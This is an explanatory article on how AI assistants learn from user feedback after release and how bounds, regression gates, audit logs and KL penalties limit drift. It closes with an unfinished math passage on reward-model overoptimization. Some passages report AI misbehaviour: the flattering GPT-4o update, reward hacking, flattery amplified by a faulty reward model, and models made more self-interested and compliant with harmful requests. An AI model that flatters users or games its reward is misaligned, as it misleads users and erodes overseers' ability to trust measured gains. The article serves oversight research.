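# Learning from user feedback after release: how bounds, regression tests and audit logs keep an AI assistant from drifting

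## How an assistant learns from its users after release

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language. Developers train the model before release, and some keep training it afterwards on users' reactions, such as ratings, emoji, complaints, and whether users keep or discard suggested edits. This creates a feedback loop, because the retrained system goes back to the same users, who react to it again. The practice became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering.

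Developers train on user reactions because users run into failures that no test team thought of, and because reactions cost far less than paid ratings. But a reaction only records whether somebody liked an answer, and people sometimes like bad answers.

Sorrel, an assistant invented as an example, drafts and edits letters for 200,000 office workers. The company behind it releases a retrained version every month.

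### Once round the loop

A user asks Sorrel to shorten a letter to a landlord, reads the draft, presses thumbs-down and types "too stiff, and you dropped the move-out date". The company's servers store the request, the draft, the click and the message.

Much of what the servers store should never be used for training. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the logs of a large Chinese assistant. They used only logs from people who had joined an opt-in programme, and they removed identifying details and discarded sexual, violent and otherwise harmful conversations before searching the rest for signs of satisfaction or annoyance. A company that trains on its logs needs much the same steps.

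Next, a person or program has to work out what to learn from the message. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a single message can mix a correction, a preference and a new request. Their system splits each message into parts and compares every part with the original request. A part may identify something that any valid answer needed, a refinement that suits this case, or nothing that should change the model. The missing date in the landlord's letter is an error, while "too stiff" is a preference about that one letter. If the company treats the whole message as one lesson, Sorrel may start using a chatty tone in every user's letters to their landlord.

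The remaining material becomes either a score for the draft or an example of a better one. At the end of the month, engineers train a candidate version on several thousand such records and test it against the current version. They may also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the candidate and the rest keep the current version. If the results satisfy them, they release the candidate to everyone.

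The next month's reactions come from people using the new version, who may not be the same people as before, and this makes the data hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or decisions took up a growing share of the sample, and the researchers could not attribute the rise to any single cause. New releases may have changed who used Claude, who rated it, and how they behaved. Better models may also have produced fewer basic failures to complain about, which would leave other kinds of conversation over-represented among the ratings. Similarly, if Sorrel's approval rises after an update, Sorrel may have improved, or the annoyed users may have left.

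### Explicit and implicit signals

Explicit signals are ratings that users give deliberately, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating, or an emoji. Implicit signals are by-products of users' work, such as keeping an edit, asking the same thing again, or leaving. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort negative implicit signals into rephrased requests, remarks that the answer is wrong (with or without the correction), and requests for something the answer left out.

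Explicit signals are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant, and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. A program that classified the tone of the developers' messages rated about 8% as positive or negative. The gap was wider in the Chinese logs, where Hong and colleagues counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions, against 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Rating an answer interrupts the user's work without helping with the task. Some users also cannot give useful feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) names four barriers to doing so, which it calls common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. For example, Sorrel users cannot usefully rate a letter if they are unable to check a legal citation in it.

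Users who give explicit feedback are a skewed sample. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to give it, and that they often hold extreme opinions. Implicit feedback is negative more often than positive, because dissatisfied users have a reason to write again while satisfied users can stop. Of the 88,920 conversations used in the paper, about 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction.

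Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model when it went along with an improper request, and that some did so to coax it into further harmful tasks. In the Claude data, conversations with the potential to distort beliefs, values or decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This does not prove that people prefer being misled, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, it suggests that training on thumbs ratings alone is risky.

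Even a sincere reaction is easy to misread. A user who shares a reply may be recommending it or mocking it. The classifier in the Google study tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger until the researchers separated them from text that users had typed. Even then, it agreed with human labels in only 75% of a checked sample. Hong and colleagues treat a follow-up as a bad sign if it arrives before the user could have read the answer, but that user may have found what they needed in the first line. A cautious approach is to discard unclear reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs a model that reads reactions to exclude thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, silence and moving on without comment. This discards a lot of data, and it doesn't help when a user clearly dislikes a correct answer or approves of a subtly faulty one.

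### What an update changes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its weights, to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Together, the weights define a policy, which gives each possible response a probability for a given input. Retraining all the weights lets an update change the model's behaviour most broadly, but it also leaves the most room for side effects, because a change made for one task can alter behaviour on any other.

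Engineers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Li and colleagues train two adapters, one for corrections that should apply everywhere and one for refinements that should apply only in some cases. An adapter is easy to remove, but even a small one can still change the assistant's behaviour a lot.

A third option is to retrain only the router, the component that chooses which model answers, without changing how each model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router continuously trained on signals such as users switching models, preference rates for responses and measured correctness. OpenAI later removed it for free users and those on the five-dollar plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

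Developers can also change the text that the model receives without changing its weights. Sorrel could store a note that one user wants dates written in full, and retrieve it when that user returns. The note would affect only that user, while a line added to the prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, would affect all 200,000 users.

An update that changes weights can train the model in two main ways. One is supervised fine-tuning, which uses pairs of an input $x$ and a wanted output $y$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $y_t$ is the next piece of the wanted output. This makes each piece more probable given the input and the pieces before it. The method needs a good answer to copy, which a thumbs-down does not supply. Sorrel's developers could use letters that users had corrected by hand.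 Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the disappointing answers using the user's complaint. Training on the rewrites helped with short, human-designed questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response the model produces. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, which raises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. Users cannot score millions of trial responses, so developers usually train a reward model to predict how people would rate each one, and use its prediction as $r$. These predictions are often wrong. The reward model that Hong and colleagues trained on real reactions matched the user's verdict in 77.2% of cases, on a test set where guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring response more probable, including those the reward model has overrated. Reward hacking means raising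 the measured reward in a way that does not serve its purpose.

A related method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. It takes pairs of responses, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), and trains the policy to increase

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen version used to measure how far the new model has moved during training. Wang and colleagues run this in rounds. They keep the answer that annoyed a user as the rejected one, and in each round the latest version of the model writes a new answer to pair with it.

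### Drift and regression

Suppose that Sorrel's users give slightly more thumbs-up to drafts that open with a compliment on their writing. Each monthly update raises the share of replies that open with a compliment by four percentage points, so after ten updates it reaches 40%. Scores for spelling, accuracy and formatting have not changed. Nobody at the company chose or even discussed making the assistant flattering. This is drift, a change in behaviour that accumulates over updates without anyone having decided on the total. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes drift similarly, drawing on research on information systems, where it emerges gradually from everyday use of a technology rather than from a single decision.

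Suppose the June update leaves Sorrel unable to write dates in the format a client's legal template requires. The template rejects every letter, and complaints arrive the same morning. This is a regression, something the previous version did acceptably and the new version does worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives examples from a small manual comparison of Claude models, some of which added explanations when asked only for code, or failed on tasks involving structured data.

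The date failure was easy to spot because it affected every letter. A scattered regression can go unnoticed when the average improves. If the old Sorrel passes 800 of 1,000 test items and the new one passes 830, the new version may have gained 70 items and lost 40. Sheng and Lu (2026) call such a loss a negative flip in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's successes that the new version fails, here 40/800, or 5%.

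Counting flips would not reveal the compliments, because no item goes from right to wrong. *RADE* (2026) proposes a statistic for silent changes between consecutive versions,

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or passing the matter to a person. It would register a Sorrel that had begun to refuse more letters. A flattering letter and a plain one both count as answers, so here $D$ stays at zero, a limit that *RADE* acknowledges. Measuring compliments directly would help only if the company also compared distant versions. A test that tolerates a five-point change from one month to the next passes all ten updates.

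A broad score may also miss a shift in character that is concentrated in a few traits. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately changed two small models by training them on subtly harmful advice. The models became clearly more self-interested and more compliant with harmful requests, but a single score across all the test questions would have missed this concentrated change.

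### Where control can act

The company behind Sorrel can intervene at several points in the feedback loop, each suited to a different failure. To prevent bad lessons, it can control what enters training and keep out private data, misread reactions, organised voting, and praise for things the assistant should not do. For instance, it might drop unclear reactions and limit how many ratings any one account can contribute.

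A developer can also set a bound, which is a limit fixed in advance on how much an update may change behaviour. Developers often measure the change in nats as KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A softer method is to penalise distance during training, as Li and colleagues do to keep their corrected model near its earlier behaviour. Both methods are meant to stop an update from departing abruptly from a version people already know, or from fitting the reward model's errors too closely. Neither necessarily stops drift. If Sorrel's engineers reset the reference model to last month's release each time, they limit the change in each update but not the total over a year.

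Before release, a candidate may have to pass a set of tests called a regression gate. The gate catches lost skills, but only those that somebody thought to test. The date format would have failed in June if the tests had included the legal template.

An audit log is a protected record of the data, settings, test results and approvals behind each update. If the company sees that Sorrel has changed, it can use the log to find out when and why, although the log does not prevent a bad release by itself. Facchini recommends recording the model version for every response, so that anyone looking at an old letter can tell which model wrote it.

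The remaining control is rollback, which returns users to an earlier version and limits how long a failure lasts once someone has noticed it. Rollback can be partial, as in a scheme Sheng and Lu sketch that sends only the riskiest requests back to the old model. The company must have kept the old version in working order. Rollback also doesn't remove the feedback users gave on the bad version, and unless the records show which version each user was rating, that feedback goes into the next round of training with the rest.

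## Alexa: a cap on how far each update may depart from the live system

In 2022, Amazon researchers published two papers on how one part of Alexa, the company's voice assistant, learned from customers' reactions. Engineers could retrain that part every day, and a numerical limit restricted how much each update could change it. The papers give the formulas for the limit and report tests on millions of customers. They describe a past system, because Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around large language models.

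### Choosing a skill

A skill is a program that handles one kind of request, such as playing music or placing an order. When a customer spoke, Alexa turned the sound into text and drew up a ranked list of possible interpretations. A component called the skill router then picked one interpretation and a skill to answer it. The first paper, *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee, Nam and colleagues, 2022), gives examples of requests that were routed differently after retraining. The older router sent "get some cheeto puffs" to a question-answering skill, while the retrained one sent it to shopping. The retrained router also made new mistakes, such as sending "play announcement", which the older router had handled correctly, to the skill that fetches messages.

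Developers kept adding skills and changing old ones, so Amazon could not afford to have people label the right choice for every request. Customers' reactions were a cheaper source of feedback. Sarikaya's *Why ambient computing needs self-learning* lists interruptions and rephrased requests among Alexa's implicit signals, and answers to "Did I answer your question?" among its explicit ones. Kachuee and colleagues combined both kinds of feedback with other models' predictions into one reward for each routing decision.

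A long A/B test before every release would have been too slow to keep up with new skills. Another Alexa component, for example, rewrote requests that the system had misunderstood. Engineers refreshed its models daily, but its A/B test lasted nearly six weeks, according to *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022). Releasing every new router untested was also risky. A router trained only to raise the reward could improve on average while getting worse at rare requests. It could also try many poor choices, which customers would have to put up with until the next update. Kachuee and colleagues therefore limited how far each update could move and estimated its effect from existing logs.

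### The replication rate

For each request $x$, the router gives every candidate skill a probability. The replication rate measures how much of that probability stays in place when a new policy $\pi$ replaces the live policy $\pi_0$:

$$R(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_0(a \mid x)\right|.$$

The sum runs over the candidates $a$ and is called the L1 distance. Suppose the live router gives shopping a probability of 0.9 and question-answering 0.1, and the new router gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Each probability changes by 0.2, so the L1 distance is 0.4 and the replication rate is $1 - 0.4/2 = 0.8$. Halving the distance avoids counting the same change twice, since any probability taken from one skill is added to another. The rate is 1 when nothing has changed and 0 when the two policies have no skill in common.

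The result is close, but not always equal, to the share of requests that both routers would send to the same skill. In the example, two independent random choices would match only 66% of the time. The difference was small for Alexa because the routers chose something other than their top candidate in fewer than 0.3% of cases.

Kachuee and colleagues averaged the rate separately for each intent, meaning the action the customer seemed to want. An average over all traffic would have hidden a large change in a rare kind of request among millions of ordinary ones.

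### Mixing a learner with a copy

The first paper enforces the limit with two models, a learning policy that trains on rewards and a replicating policy that trains to copy the live router's choices. For each request, a random draw decides which policy chooses the skill. The engineers set how often each policy is used, which determines how much the combined system can change.

Let $\kappa$ be the learner's replication rate for some intent and $\tilde\kappa$ the minimum that the engineers want. If the replicator copies the live system perfectly and handles a share $m$ of requests, the combined rate is $m + (1-m)\kappa$. Setting this equal to $\tilde\kappa$ and solving gives

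$$m = \frac{\tilde\kappa - \kappa}{1 - \kappa},$$

or $m = 0$ if the learner already meets the target. Suppose the learner agrees with the live system 90% of the time and the target is 99%. Then $m = 0.09/0.10$, and the replicator must handle 90% of requests. The learner handles the other 10% and changes a tenth of those, which comes to 1% of the total.

The design is easy to add to an existing system because neither model's training has to account for the limit. But the random draw blocks good changes as often as bad ones, so customers in this example would get only a tenth of any improvement the learner had made. Someone who repeated a request might also get a different skill the second time.

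The formula also assumes that the replicator copies the live router perfectly. If it matched the router only 99% of the time, the combined rate in the example would be $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 98.1%, almost a full point below the target.

### Judging an update from old logs

Before releasing a new router, the engineers had to estimate how customers would react to choices that it had not yet made. This is off-policy evaluation. Kachuee and colleagues used a method called inverse propensity scoring, which reweights the logged rewards:

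$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward that followed logged action $a_i$. A logged action gets more weight if the new policy would take it more often than the old one did.

Suppose the live router handled 1,000 similar requests. It sent 800 to shopping, where half the customers were satisfied, and 200 to question-answering, where 90% were, so 580 customers (58%) were satisfied overall. A new router would send 20% to shopping and 80% to question-answering. Each of the 400 satisfied shopping customers therefore gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and each of the 180 satisfied question-answering customers gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Without any customer having used the new router, its estimated satisfaction rate is $(400 \times 0.25 + 180 \times 4)/1000$, or 82%.

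The method works badly when the old router almost never made the choice being evaluated. If it picked a skill once in 1,000 requests and the new one would always pick it, a single lucky reaction counts as 1,000. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but the cap biases the estimate. The logs also contain no evidence about choices the old router never made. Limiting how much the router changes eases the problem, because the weights stay near 1 when the two routers make similar choices.

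Kachuee and colleagues checked the estimates against guardrails, conditions that experts had written in advance for particular types of request. The measurements included the estimated reward, the L1 distance and the average weight, which should be close to 1 if the estimate is sound. They also calculated replication separately for interactions that had gone badly and those that had gone well. This helps because a new router should change the decisions that annoyed people and mostly keep the others.

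If an update failed a guardrail, the system aborted the release and a human expert investigated. If it passed, the system released it automatically, and the engineers then compared its measured performance with the estimate.

### The test on six million customers

Kachuee and colleagues ran an A/B test on about 6 million customers. The control group kept a router trained by an older method, while the treatment group received four new hybrid routers, one a week. The minimum replication rate for each intent was 90%, much looser than the 99% the paper uses as an example elsewhere. The learner changed every week, but the replicator remained a fixed copy of the control group's router.

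The treatment group's average reward was higher than the control group's, and the gap generally widened with successive updates. The estimates from logs correlated with the rewards measured in the live test at 0.89. The estimates' absolute values were inaccurate, so they were better for comparing two routers than for predicting how satisfied customers would be.

The fourth update was an exception to the upward trend. Off-policy evaluation had estimated the third router's reward at 93.88% and the fourth's at 93.75%, and customers' reactions confirmed the fall. The system had released the update anyway because the predicted loss was within the guardrail's tolerance. The guardrail needs some tolerance, since blocking every tiny predicted loss would block many harmless updates by chance. However, several small losses in a row could each pass, like the monthly rise in Sorrel's compliments.

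The test lasted only four weeks. An earlier trial ran for 49 days, with seven updates to the learner and two to the replicator. The researchers report steady improvement, but technical problems disrupted the trial's schedule, so it is weaker evidence about how the method behaves over a longer period.

### A separate limit for each domain

The second paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* (Kachuee and Lee, 2022), drops the replicator and trains one router that takes the limit into account while it learns. Kachuee and Lee object to the random mixture because the learner trains without regard to the limit, and because the mixture may not protect small groups of requests well enough.

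In their system, an expert sets a minimum and a maximum replication rate for each domain, a broad area such as music or shopping. The most detailed configuration they tested was this:

| Domain | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 99% | 100% |
| Music | 90% | 97% |
| Knowledge | 80% | 95% |
| Everything else | 98% | 100% |

Shopping gets a tight limit because a mistaken purchase does more harm than a dull answer to a trivia question. The maximum for knowledge instead pushes the new router to change at least 5% of its behaviour, so that the logs will contain user reactions to alternatives.

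During training, a router that breaks a limit incurs a penalty. If $L$ is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the estimated reward rises, the router for domain $k$ minimises the average of

$$L + e^{u_k}\max\left(0,\ c_k^{\min} - R(x)\right) + e^{v_k}\max\left(0,\ R(x) - c_k^{\max}\right).$$

Both penalty terms are zero while the replication rate stays between its limits, $c_k^{\min}$ and $c_k^{\max}$. The numbers $u_k$ and $v_k$ control the size of the penalty for a violation. If the penalty is too small, the limits don't constrain the router, and if it is too large, the router learns little. Finding good values by hand for 27 domains before every update would take too long.

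Kachuee and Lee therefore let the training process adjust them. The program first copies the router and trains the copy for one step with the current penalties. It then measures on fresh data how far the copy breaks the limits, weighting rare and common domains equally. Next it changes $u_k$ and $v_k$ in the direction that would have reduced those violations, then trains the real router for one step. An older method, which the paper uses for comparison, keeps raising the penalties as long as any violation remains, and it was much more sensitive to its settings.

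The configuration in the table was tested only on logged data. Averaged over domains, the adaptive penalty removed 78% of the violations that an unrestricted router would have produced, while the older method removed 62%. Keeping behaviour closer to the live system lowered the estimated reward from 89.45% to 88.41%. About a fifth of the violations remained, so the limits are targets that training sometimes misses. A company that needs a guarantee for shopping still has to measure the finished router and withhold it if the rate is too low.

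For the live test, Kachuee and Lee set a minimum of 99% for all domains. They tried the mixture and the adaptive penalty in separate one-week phases, each with about 3 million customers in the treatment group and 3 million in the control group.

| Method | Replication of the live router | Change in reward against control |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 98.13% | −0.01% (not significant) |
| Adaptive penalty | 99.11% | +0.19% (significant) |

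The penalised router changed less than half as many decisions and was the only one to improve the reward. This is probably because training with a penalty makes a change only where the expected gain outweighs the penalty, while the mixture lets changes through at random. The mixture also missed its 99% target. Kachuee and Lee do not explain why, but an imperfect replicator would produce a miss of about this size.

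The 0.19% gain was small, about a fifth of the 1% that Kachuee and colleagues describe as a significant improvement in an already heavily tuned system. The two methods ran in different weeks, so the comparison between them is indirect. Training with limits took two to three times as much computation as training without them.

### Failures too narrow for an average

Kachuee and Lee acknowledge that their domains divide up requests arbitrarily and that experts have to write the limits by hand. Any such division can hide a failure. For example, if a company caps change in home automation at 1% of requests, an update could still misdirect every garage door request, as long as those requests make up less than 1% of the domain.

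A year later, the same group at Amazon added a safeguard for individual requests. In *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems*, Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues (2023) collected about 50 examples from 10 to 15 failures that users had reported. Each example recorded either a bad choice that the router must not repeat or the choice that users wanted. Every new router had to handle these examples before release.

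Engineers usually first handled a reported failure with a hot-fix, a hand-written rule that diverted the affected requests from the router. A later update could make the rule miss those requests and expose customers to the old failure again. The test therefore covered both whether the router would fail on an example and whether the request would reach the router. If the probability of failure is 0.7 and the probability of reaching the router is 0.6, the probability of both is between $0.7 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.3$ and 0.6. Ahuja and colleagues compared the lower figure with the release threshold to avoid blocking updates needlessly. This choice is lenient, because the real risk in this example could be twice as high. When an update failed the test, operators corrected the hot-fix until the update passed.

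The researchers also added the examples to the training data, with the lowest possible reward for bad choices and the highest for good ones, so that the router could eventually work without the hot-fixes. This repaired 70% of the failures among the examples used for training and all of those in the held-out set, which contained only about 17 examples. Ahuja and colleagues describe the method as deployed in Amazon's live system. It protects against the return of known failures, but a new failure enters the set only after someone encounters and reports it.

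### How permitted changes add up

In the six-million-customer test, the reference model was fixed, because the replicator never changed and the paper compares every router with the original behaviour. The four routers replicated 98.06%, 98.01%, 97.75% and 97.71% of that behaviour. The total departure grew with each update, but its size was visible.

The reference was meant to move in normal operation. Kachuee and colleagues planned to retrain the learner daily and the replicator weekly on recent logs. Those logs would contain the learner's choices, so the replicator would gradually absorb them. Retraining the replicator less often slows this movement but does not limit the total. Kachuee and Lee likewise measure change from the current live policy, which every release replaces.

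Suppose a company releases one update a week, and each must route at least 99% of requests the same way as the previous version. How much of the original behaviour remains after a year depends on which requests change. If every update changes the same 1%, the final router still agrees with the original on 99% of requests. If each update changes a different 1%, agreement falls to $1 - 52 \times 0.01$, or 48%. It cannot fall further, because the L1 distance between the first and last versions cannot exceed the sum of the weekly distances.

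A middle case assumes that every update changes a random 1% of requests, regardless of what earlier updates changed, and that no request ever returns to its original skill. The share that has never changed is then

$$0.99^{52} \approx 0.59.$$

After 52 weekly updates that each passed a 99% test, agreement with the original would be about 59%. The knowledge domain's looser maximum of 95% requires a change of at least 5%, and 52 such weekly changes would leave about 7% agreement under the same assumptions. These figures are illustrations, since neither paper reports a year of updates and real changes often overlap or reverse.

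Comparing every update with the same fixed version would prevent this accumulation. If every update had to replicate 95% of the January router's choices, the December version would do so too. But some of the skills that the January router chose might no longer exist, and the router would have to ignore better ones that developers had added since. As customers and skills changed, the limit would block more and more useful updates.

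A company could use both references, requiring 99% agreement with last week's version and 95% with a version someone approved on a particular date. Five updates of 1% each cannot break the 95% limit, because together they change at most 5%. In the middle case, the sixth would break it. Someone would then have to review the total change and decide whether to approve a new reference. The audit log could record the approval and list what had changed since the last one. The company would have to choose the requests for this comparison carefully, since a sample from last January might include few of the things customers ask for now.

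### Why the method is harder to apply to free text

A skill router chooses from a short list for each request, so engineers can directly compare the probabilities that two routers give to every option. Two routers that pick the same skill have made the same decision. An assistant that writes its own replies has too many possible replies to compare this way. If a language model can choose among 50,000 pieces of text at each step, it has about $10^{94}$ possible replies of 20 pieces.

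Engineers can still estimate the replication rate by sampling replies from the old model and calculating how likely the new model is to produce them. But the rate doesn't distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. Suppose two versions of Sorrel agree on 99% of word choices, and the disagreements fall at random. They would write an identical 200-word letter only about 13% of the time, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Most of the differences might be harmless synonyms, but a single changed word can turn "you must leave by June" into "you may leave by June". A limit tight enough to prevent that change would also block nearly all the others.

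Off-policy evaluation also becomes harder, because the weight for a whole letter is the product of the weights for all its words. If a new model makes each of 200 words 5% more probable, the letter's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If it makes each word 5% less probable, the weight is close to zero. With weights this uneven, almost all of the estimate would come from a few letters.

Some parts of the Alexa method do carry over. A company could send a fixed share of requests to the old model, as the random mixture did, but this would not limit what the new model wrote in response to the rest. It could also compare the two models' choices when the options form a short list, such as which tool to use or whether to refuse a request. For the wording, developers usually penalise the KL divergence between the new model and a reference model.

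### Alexa since the move to language models

Alexa+, Amazon's new version of Alexa, went into early access in March 2025 and opened to all users in the United States in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout*. Amazon's vice president for Alexa calls the change a total rearchitecture in Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026). He says that the assistant now uses more than 70 models, and that Amazon shapes their behaviour with training data, post-training and reinforcement learning.

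The new system still contains a router, which Amazon says in its launch post matches each request with the most suitable language model. A replication rate could measure changes in that choice, but not changes in what the chosen model writes. Amazon also acknowledges in the post that language models often give different answers to the same question.

Customers' interactions with Alexa still help train Amazon's models, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, and people review an extremely small sample of them. Customers can click a thumbs-down or tell Alexa that they want to report an issue. They can also delete their recordings, but Amazon may keep using systems already trained on them, so deleting the data that taught a model something wrong does not remove what it learned.

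In a job advertisement for Alexa+, Amazon seeks an engineer to run "self-learning pipelines" that turn customers' use of the assistant into permanent improvements, with agents improving from week to week. The advertisement also asks for large-scale evaluation systems with reproducible results. It is weak evidence of how Alexa+ works or how often it is updated, since it may describe what Amazon hopes to build.

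Amazon has published much less about its safeguards for these updates than it did in 2022. Its *Generative AI Development Disclosure* mentions automated and human evaluation, monitoring and user feedback, but states no limit on how much an update may change behaviour. Amazon may well have such limits internally. Without a published figure or reference version, nobody outside the company can work out how much the assistant's behaviour could change in a year.

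## The KL penalty: what it limits in a language model and what it misses

A KL penalty discourages changes that move a language model away from its reference model, much as the minimum replication rate limited changes in Alexa's choice of skills. Meta used one when it trained models on users' heart reactions. The penalty restrains the average change in a model's output on the prompts where developers measure it. It can therefore miss a harmful change that has little effect on that average or appears on other prompts.

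### How KL divergence measures change

For an input $x$, the KL divergence of a new policy $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Engineers cannot sum over every possible reply $y$, so they sample replies from the new model and average the logarithm of each reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. If the new model always writes a reply that the reference model wrote half the time, the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

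The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each piece of text. A shift of 0.01 nats per piece adds up to 2 nats over a letter of 200 pieces, so a published figure is hard to interpret unless the developer states whether it is per piece or for the whole reply.

KL divergence takes no account of meaning. If the reference model writes "may" instead of "must" 1% of the time, a new model that always writes "may" diverges from it by $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, at that word. Always writing an equally rare synonym of "must" would produce the same divergence, even though the meaning would be preserved.

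Losing an old habit also adds less to the KL divergence than gaining a new one. Suppose Sorrel has a 10% chance of adding a reminder about the deadline to any letter, and an update removes the reminder. The divergence is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11 nats. Raising another habit from 0.1% of letters to 10% would produce a divergence of 0.37 nats. A KL penalty is therefore weak protection against regressions in things the assistant does only occasionally.

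### A flattering reply under the penalty

With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. This is a penalty rather than a bound, because a large enough reward can pay for any distance. Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, which brings it closer to a bound.

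The best possible policy has a simple form. Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the objective for one input equals

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The expression under the fraction line does not add up to 1 over all replies. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

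The objective is now $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can change only the second term, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each of its probabilities is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

Suppose the reference version of Sorrel opens 10% of letters with flattery, and the reward model scores flattering letters one point above plain ones. With $\beta = 1$, the new probability of flattery is $0.10e/(0.10e + 0.90)$, or about 23%. A smaller $\beta$ allows much more flattery.

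| $\beta$ | Probability of flattery | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 nats |

The penalty slows the move towards flattery but doesn't correct the reward model's mistake. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, makes this point by showing that, at the optimum, the odds of one output over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If the reward model scores the worse output higher, training raises that output's odds at every value of $\beta$.

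The average can also hide where the change happened. Suppose flattery earns extra reward only in job applications, which make up 1% of Sorrel's requests, and its rate there rises from 10% to 86%. The divergence averaged over all requests is 0.016 nats, about the same as if flattery had risen from 10% to 16% across all letters. A company that sees only this average cannot tell a small change everywhere from a large change for job applicants.

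Permitted changes can also add up, as they could in Alexa's router. If the company resets the reference model every month and the reward model still scores flattery higher, each update with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of flattery by $e$. After four months the odds have grown by a factor of $e^4$, the same as in one update with $\beta = 0.25$, and flattery has reached 86%. No month's divergence exceeds 0.12 nats, and the four add up to 0.38 nats, but the divergence from the original model is 1.58 nats. Unlike the L1 distance, the total KL divergence can exceed the sum of its steps, so the sum of the monthly figures is not an upper limit on the total.

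### How true reward rises and then falls

A reward model is usually most accurate on replies like those it learned from. As training moves the assistant's replies away from these, their scores can keep rising even as the replies get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how this depends on KL divergence.

Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest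 score.

One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies by the small model's score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored far higher with the small model and much lower with the gold one. Results for single questions were erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward was approximately

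$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

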